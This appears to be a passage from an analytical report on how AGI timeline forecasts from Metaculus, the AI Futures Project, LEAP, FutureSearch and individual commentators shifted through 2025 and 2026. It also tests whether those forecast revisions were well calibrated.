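The February and March values come from copies kept by Longterm Wiki. The last row comes from a copy of a Metaculus page. The copy is dated 26 October, but a search listing gives its date as 26 July. July seems more likely because the page gives 23 September 2026 as the 25% date for weak AGI, which had already passed by late October.

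The strong AGI date moved earlier unevenly. On 20 June the Metaculus median was eight months later than in April, even though METR had published its first estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May and OpenAI had announced a notable mathematical result the same month. The median then moved 27 months earlier in five weeks, or in four months if the October date is right. Between February and August 2025, it had moved later by the same amount.

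The crowd was also more certain by the last reading, with an interquartile range of eight and a half years, half as wide as in October 2025. If the reading dates from July, forecasters expected to wait about 51 months for strong AGI, compared with 61 months in February 2025 and 94 in January 2026.

The forecast date for weak AGI moved seven months later in the seven months between 22 November 2025 and 20 June 2026, so the expected wait stayed at two years. Only the last copy shows forecasters expecting weak AGI sooner. The expected gap between weak AGI and superintelligence kept shrinking, from 33 months in October 2025 to 28.

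It is unknown whether traders on Manifold and Kalshi followed Metaculus in the summer, because the main contracts there have no usable prices from those months. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?* stood at 61% in a copy saved on 9 April 2025 and has no later dated price. *AGI When?* has no usable reading after March 2026, and Kalshi's contracts on an OpenAI announcement have none after April.

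### Coding agents and a badly timed explanation

Wiblin's account of why AGI forecasts had moved later came out just as opinion was turning. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on 3 July, Wiblin (2026) calls that account perhaps the "worst-timed thing I've ever published". Karpathy had dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, but two months later he tried some new ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

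Claude Opus 4.5 changed the most minds. In December, tens of thousands of programmers reported that they could give it a substantial project and leave it to work. Wiblin knows of no progress on continual learning, which Patel had thought agents lacked. The best explanation he has heard is that more training made each step more reliable, until handing over a long task was quicker than doing it oneself. A small improvement can have that effect. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and at 99.7% per step it completes the task 74% of the time.

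Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. By May, Wiblin reports, Anthropic as a whole was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year.

Wiblin also withdrew much of his January argument that longer thinking was making AI too expensive. By then Redwood Research had found that an AI success on METR's tasks still cost about 3% as much as human work. Models were thinking for much longer mainly because they were attempting bigger tasks, which also take people longer.

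His argument that AI is poor at messy work also held up, and he counts this as the only evidence from 2026 for later dates. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Both stayed open, but the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and its AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. New cafés often lose money under human managers too, so the losses are weaker evidence than the odd decisions.

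On balance, Wiblin moved his own AGI date about a year earlier. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" to see AI research fully automated in 2027. By July he could imagine that and thought 2028 plausible, though he still saw a real chance it would take until the mid-2030s.

### What the mathematics results changed

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, the question of how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An original proof might be a sign that AI can produce new ideas and therefore do research.

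It did not change Wiblin's forecast. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few had tried to disprove it. The proof borrowed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, which suits a model trained on nearly everything, and one mathematician had tried the same approach but given up because it was so tedious. OpenAI also didn't disclose how much computing power it had used on other problems without success. In any case, Wiblin already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics.

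That judgment came before the much larger results of the autumn. On 13 November Patel, whose interviews had encouraged longer forecasts a year earlier, said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind, and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. He now expected superintelligence by 2030. He and Wiblin could accept the same results and still disagree about their importance, which depends on whether skill in mathematics carries over to AI research.

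### The AI Futures Project's revisions

*AI 2027* gives dated forecasts with reasons, so changes to them are easier to examine than changes in a crowd's forecasts. Its main milestone early in the year was an "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. On 2 April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Results for new models and a revised set of METR tasks had persuaded the forecasters that time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons doubled every four months instead of every five and a half.

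Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which alone brings the date forward by about six months at his new pace. Roughly a third of his revision therefore came from a judgment about what a benchmark score means, as in the invented case of Tom, who changed his AGI date without changing his forecast for METR.

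Progress was still slower than in the group's original scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to 75% in July as more data came in. So forecasters had good reason to abandon the fastest predictions of early 2025, even though many then overcorrected.

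On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Less than three months later, they changed their views sharply. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

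All the authors now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

The group's methods agree only roughly. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the group kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold estimate, the median was February 2027. The group wrote quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. The estimate behind the revision concerns a single company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. A speed-up at the low end of that range would have required a much smaller revision.

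In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought people were making updates they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. But he also worried that some were overreacting, and he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

### Forecasters outside the platforms

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasts, one from Metaculus and most of the others from individual researchers. All predict roughly the same event, the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of the predicted dates moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Over the whole of 2025, only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his date earlier, while several others, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anthropic's chief executive,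 Dario Amodei, moved theirs later. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

The agreement is striking, but the tracker groups forecasts into four periods, so a change from January 2026 can appear under late 2025. It also leaves out people who have published only one forecast, and FutureSearch admits that its definition fits some of the people it includes only loosely.

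Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids some of these problems. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does this with AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from June to August 2025 with answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The repeated question was about the size of AI's effect on society by 2040, not about AGI. Answers used a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

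| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These averages cover only people who answered both times, so, unlike on Metaculus, newcomers cannot explain the rise. The change was modest. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. The first survey began before GPT-5's launch and ended after it, and the institute did not repeat the question in the winter, when forecasts put AGI furthest in the future. Panellists may therefore have lowered their expectations in the autumn and raised them again later, or raised them gradually throughout.

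LEAP asked about AGI only in 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every desk-based occupation and costs no more than five times as much as they do, with no need for a robot. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. After including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' probability reaches 50% in about 2057, 25 years after Metaculus's strong AGI median that April. This gap between LEAP's experts and Metaculus is far larger than any change in either group's forecast during the year.

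Superforecasters moved furthest on LEAP's scale, and their earlier forecasts may have needed the most correction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

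### When does a forecast move too much?

A well-formed forecast should not change in a predictable direction. Someone who says 40% today and is sure they will say 50% next month already has reasons to believe 50%, and should say so now. A forecast can still change a lot, as long as the possible rises and falls balance. For example, a 40% forecast could have a one-in-four chance of rising to 70% and a three-in-four chance of falling to 30%, because 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40.

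Earlier changes in a forecast should therefore not help anyone predict later ones. If rises tend to follow rises, forecasters are reacting too slowly, and if falls tend to follow rises, they are overreacting and then reversing. The test applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, because a median date predictably moves later as time passes without AGI. Even a fixed-date probability should fall a little in each month without AGI.

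AGI forecasts show signs of both slow reaction and overreaction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says the Metaculus median was 50 years away as recently as 2020. The long series of progressively earlier dates that followed looks like slow reaction. So does the winter of 2025–26, when the median date for strong AGI was pushed back three months between late November and late January while programmers were already changing their minds about agents. The move from 2030 to 2033 and back looks more like overreaction.

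The dated readings for the strong AGI question allow a rough check of the longer forecasts. The table gives the probability of AGI by two dates, again assuming that probability rises evenly between the quartiles. The last two rows extend the earlier check for overreaction and should match on average.

| Reading | AGI by April 2030 | AGI by October 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 40% | 61% |
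| 22 February 2025 | 50% | 70% |
| 9 August 2025 | 38% | 61% |
| 30 October 2025 | 33% | 57% |
| 20 June 2026 | 32% | 61% |
| July or October 2026 | 44% | 75% |
| **Sum of squared changes** | **414** | **390** |
| **Fall in uncertainty** | **−64 (a rise)** | **504** |

For April 2030, forecasters changed their minds repeatedly and ended up slightly less certain than they began, which is a sign of overreaction. For October 2036, they moved less than the fall in uncertainty would justify. The direction of the changes doesn't show a consistent error for either date. In each column, two of the four later changes continued in the direction of the previous change and two reversed it, as coin flips would on average.

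One cycle can't settle the matter, because even a perfect forecaster's probability can move away and then return close to where it began. Suppose such a forecaster starts at 40% and receives five pieces of news, each equally likely to raise or lower the forecast by eight points. In 20 of the 32 possible sequences, the forecast ends eight points from where it began. In ten of those, it ends at 48%, which is less certain than 40%, and fails the check by nearly as much as the April 2030 column does.

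A convincing test needs far more changes. The chance error in a correlation between successive changes is about 1 ÷ √*n* for *n* changes, so distinguishing a correlation of −0.3 from zero takes about 45 changes, or 11 years of readings taken every three months. FutureSearch's 15 forecasts cannot replace those years of readings. The forecasters see the same models and read each other's posts, so their joint reversal in early 2026 is closer to one observation than to 15.

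### Why the dates can't be scored yet

The late-2025 forecasts for METR's time horizons proved too low, but forecasts of an AGI date can't be scored until their questions resolve. Someone who expected robotics or messy work to delay AGI until 2033 could still be right, even if every coding result from 2026 is accurate.

Even the question's resolution would be weak evidence about which forecast was better. On 30 October 2025 the community prediction gave strong AGI about a 45% chance of arriving by July 2032, and in the last reading from 2026 it gave about 57%. AGI arriving by then would favour the newer forecast by 57 to 45, and AGI not arriving would favour the older one by 55 to 43, which is only about 1.3 to 1 in either case.
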